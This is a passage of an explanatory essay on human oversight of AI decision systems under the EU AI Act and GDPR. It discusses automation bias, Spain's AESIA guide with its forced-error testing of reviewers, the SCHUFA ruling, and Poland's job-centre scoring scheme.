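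Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. One of these is algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when it is more accurate. They warn that a provider worried only about automation bias has an incentive to make overseers too sceptical, for example by displaying doubts about correct results. In an abstaining system, the equivalent would be a higher threshold, which would make the provider look cautious but leave the deployer to pay for the extra reviews.

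### Practical advice from Spain

The official technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, could settle some of these questions, but it was still in development in December 2025. That month Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), revised its guide to Article 14. The guide is not legally binding and contains no staffing ratios or limits on queues. Its advice on workload is indirect, and some of it would increase the workload.

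For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many, although it acknowledges that high volume often makes this impossible. It is less supportive of letting the system act first and having people correct it later, because the harm may be hard to reverse. Its recommendation to validate each action goes further than Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system but not that they approve every decision.

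If a person had to validate every proposal, the invented system would need 10,000 reviews a day, 20 times what the team can do. A shift in the data would then add no cases to the queue, though it would make some of them slower to review. But 95% of the proposals would be right, and reviewers who rarely see errors tend to miss them. An operator with a fixed team might protect people better by having the team check the 500 riskiest cases and a random sample of the rest, but it would have to justify departing from the guide's advice.

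AESIA's most useful idea for reviewer capacity is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In one example, a doctor must spot an unsuitable insulin dose. The provider builds the function, and the deployer uses it for training and for testing before release. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause harm.

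A deployer could run the same test at two speeds. Suppose ten reviewers each get 20 planted errors at their normal pace and another 20 at the pace a surge would require. If they catch 170 of the 200 at the normal pace and 140 at the faster one, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and the deployer can roughly estimate how many more errors reviewers would miss when hurried. For a system that abstains, the test should also include cases without any proposal, since reviewers have nothing to approve in those cases. AESIA does not suggest varying the speed, but the forced-error mode would make this easy.

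The guide also recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took. With time stamps, these records would show the share of proposals that people change and whether it drops on busy days. They would also provide most of the evidence Laux and Ruschemeier's experts would want.

AESIA's own scheme also requires a way to deactivate the system immediately and a business continuity plan to restore the process afterwards. The plan is a good place to record reviewer capacity. The invented team is fully occupied at an abstention rate of 5%, so its plan could provide for extra reviewers at 4.5% and state which cases may wait if the rate goes higher.

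### The GDPR's test of human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. A lender whose abstaining system refuses loans by itself needs one of these exceptions for the cases the system decides. For the cases the system hands over, the lender will normally argue that a person made the decision.

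That argument fails if the person's involvement was a formality. In their 2018 guidelines, EU data-protection authorities stated that human involvement has to be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Laux and Ruschemeier still find the required level of involvement unclear, and think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

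In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people's ability to repay. SCHUFA calculated the score, and a bank decided on the loan. The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the bank's choice depends decisively on it, even though bank staff can decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer can follow Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and make its staff aware of automation bias, yet still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

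The judgment matters for overloaded reviewers, although it was not about abstention. Suppose a lender's staff normally examine each uncertain application but, during a surge, approve whatever the system suggests. The software and the written procedure have not changed, but the suggestion now determines the result. On the court's reasoning, the lender may have started making automated decisions without intending to. Hiding the suggestion would reduce this risk, because the reviewer would have to decide from the file.

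The GDPR therefore comes closer than the AI Act to testing whether reviewers have enough time, since someone without time to read the file can hardly consider the relevant data. But it applies that test after the event, one decision at a time, and covers only decisions about people that are based on their personal data, so it would not help with a queue of cars at dark traffic lights.

Polish job centres provide an example of formal human control. From 2014 a computer program sorted unemployed people into three categories based on an interview, and the category determined which kinds of help they could get. Clerks could change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

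The low rate alone would not prove rubber-stamping, just as the approval rates of coding agents would not. The reasons are better evidence. Under the AI Act, a clerk who fears a supervisor arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires, and a clerk who thinks the computer is objective shows the automation bias that Article 14 addresses. The Act has no such provision for lack of time, which would have to come under "necessary support". The Act also may not cover a program like this at all. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that SCHUFA's scoring counts as an AI system under the Act's definition, and the same doubt applies to a simple scoring of interview answers.

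The program never abstained, so the clerks were short of time even without a surge. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because a statute should have set out which data it used, and the government abandoned the scheme in 2019.
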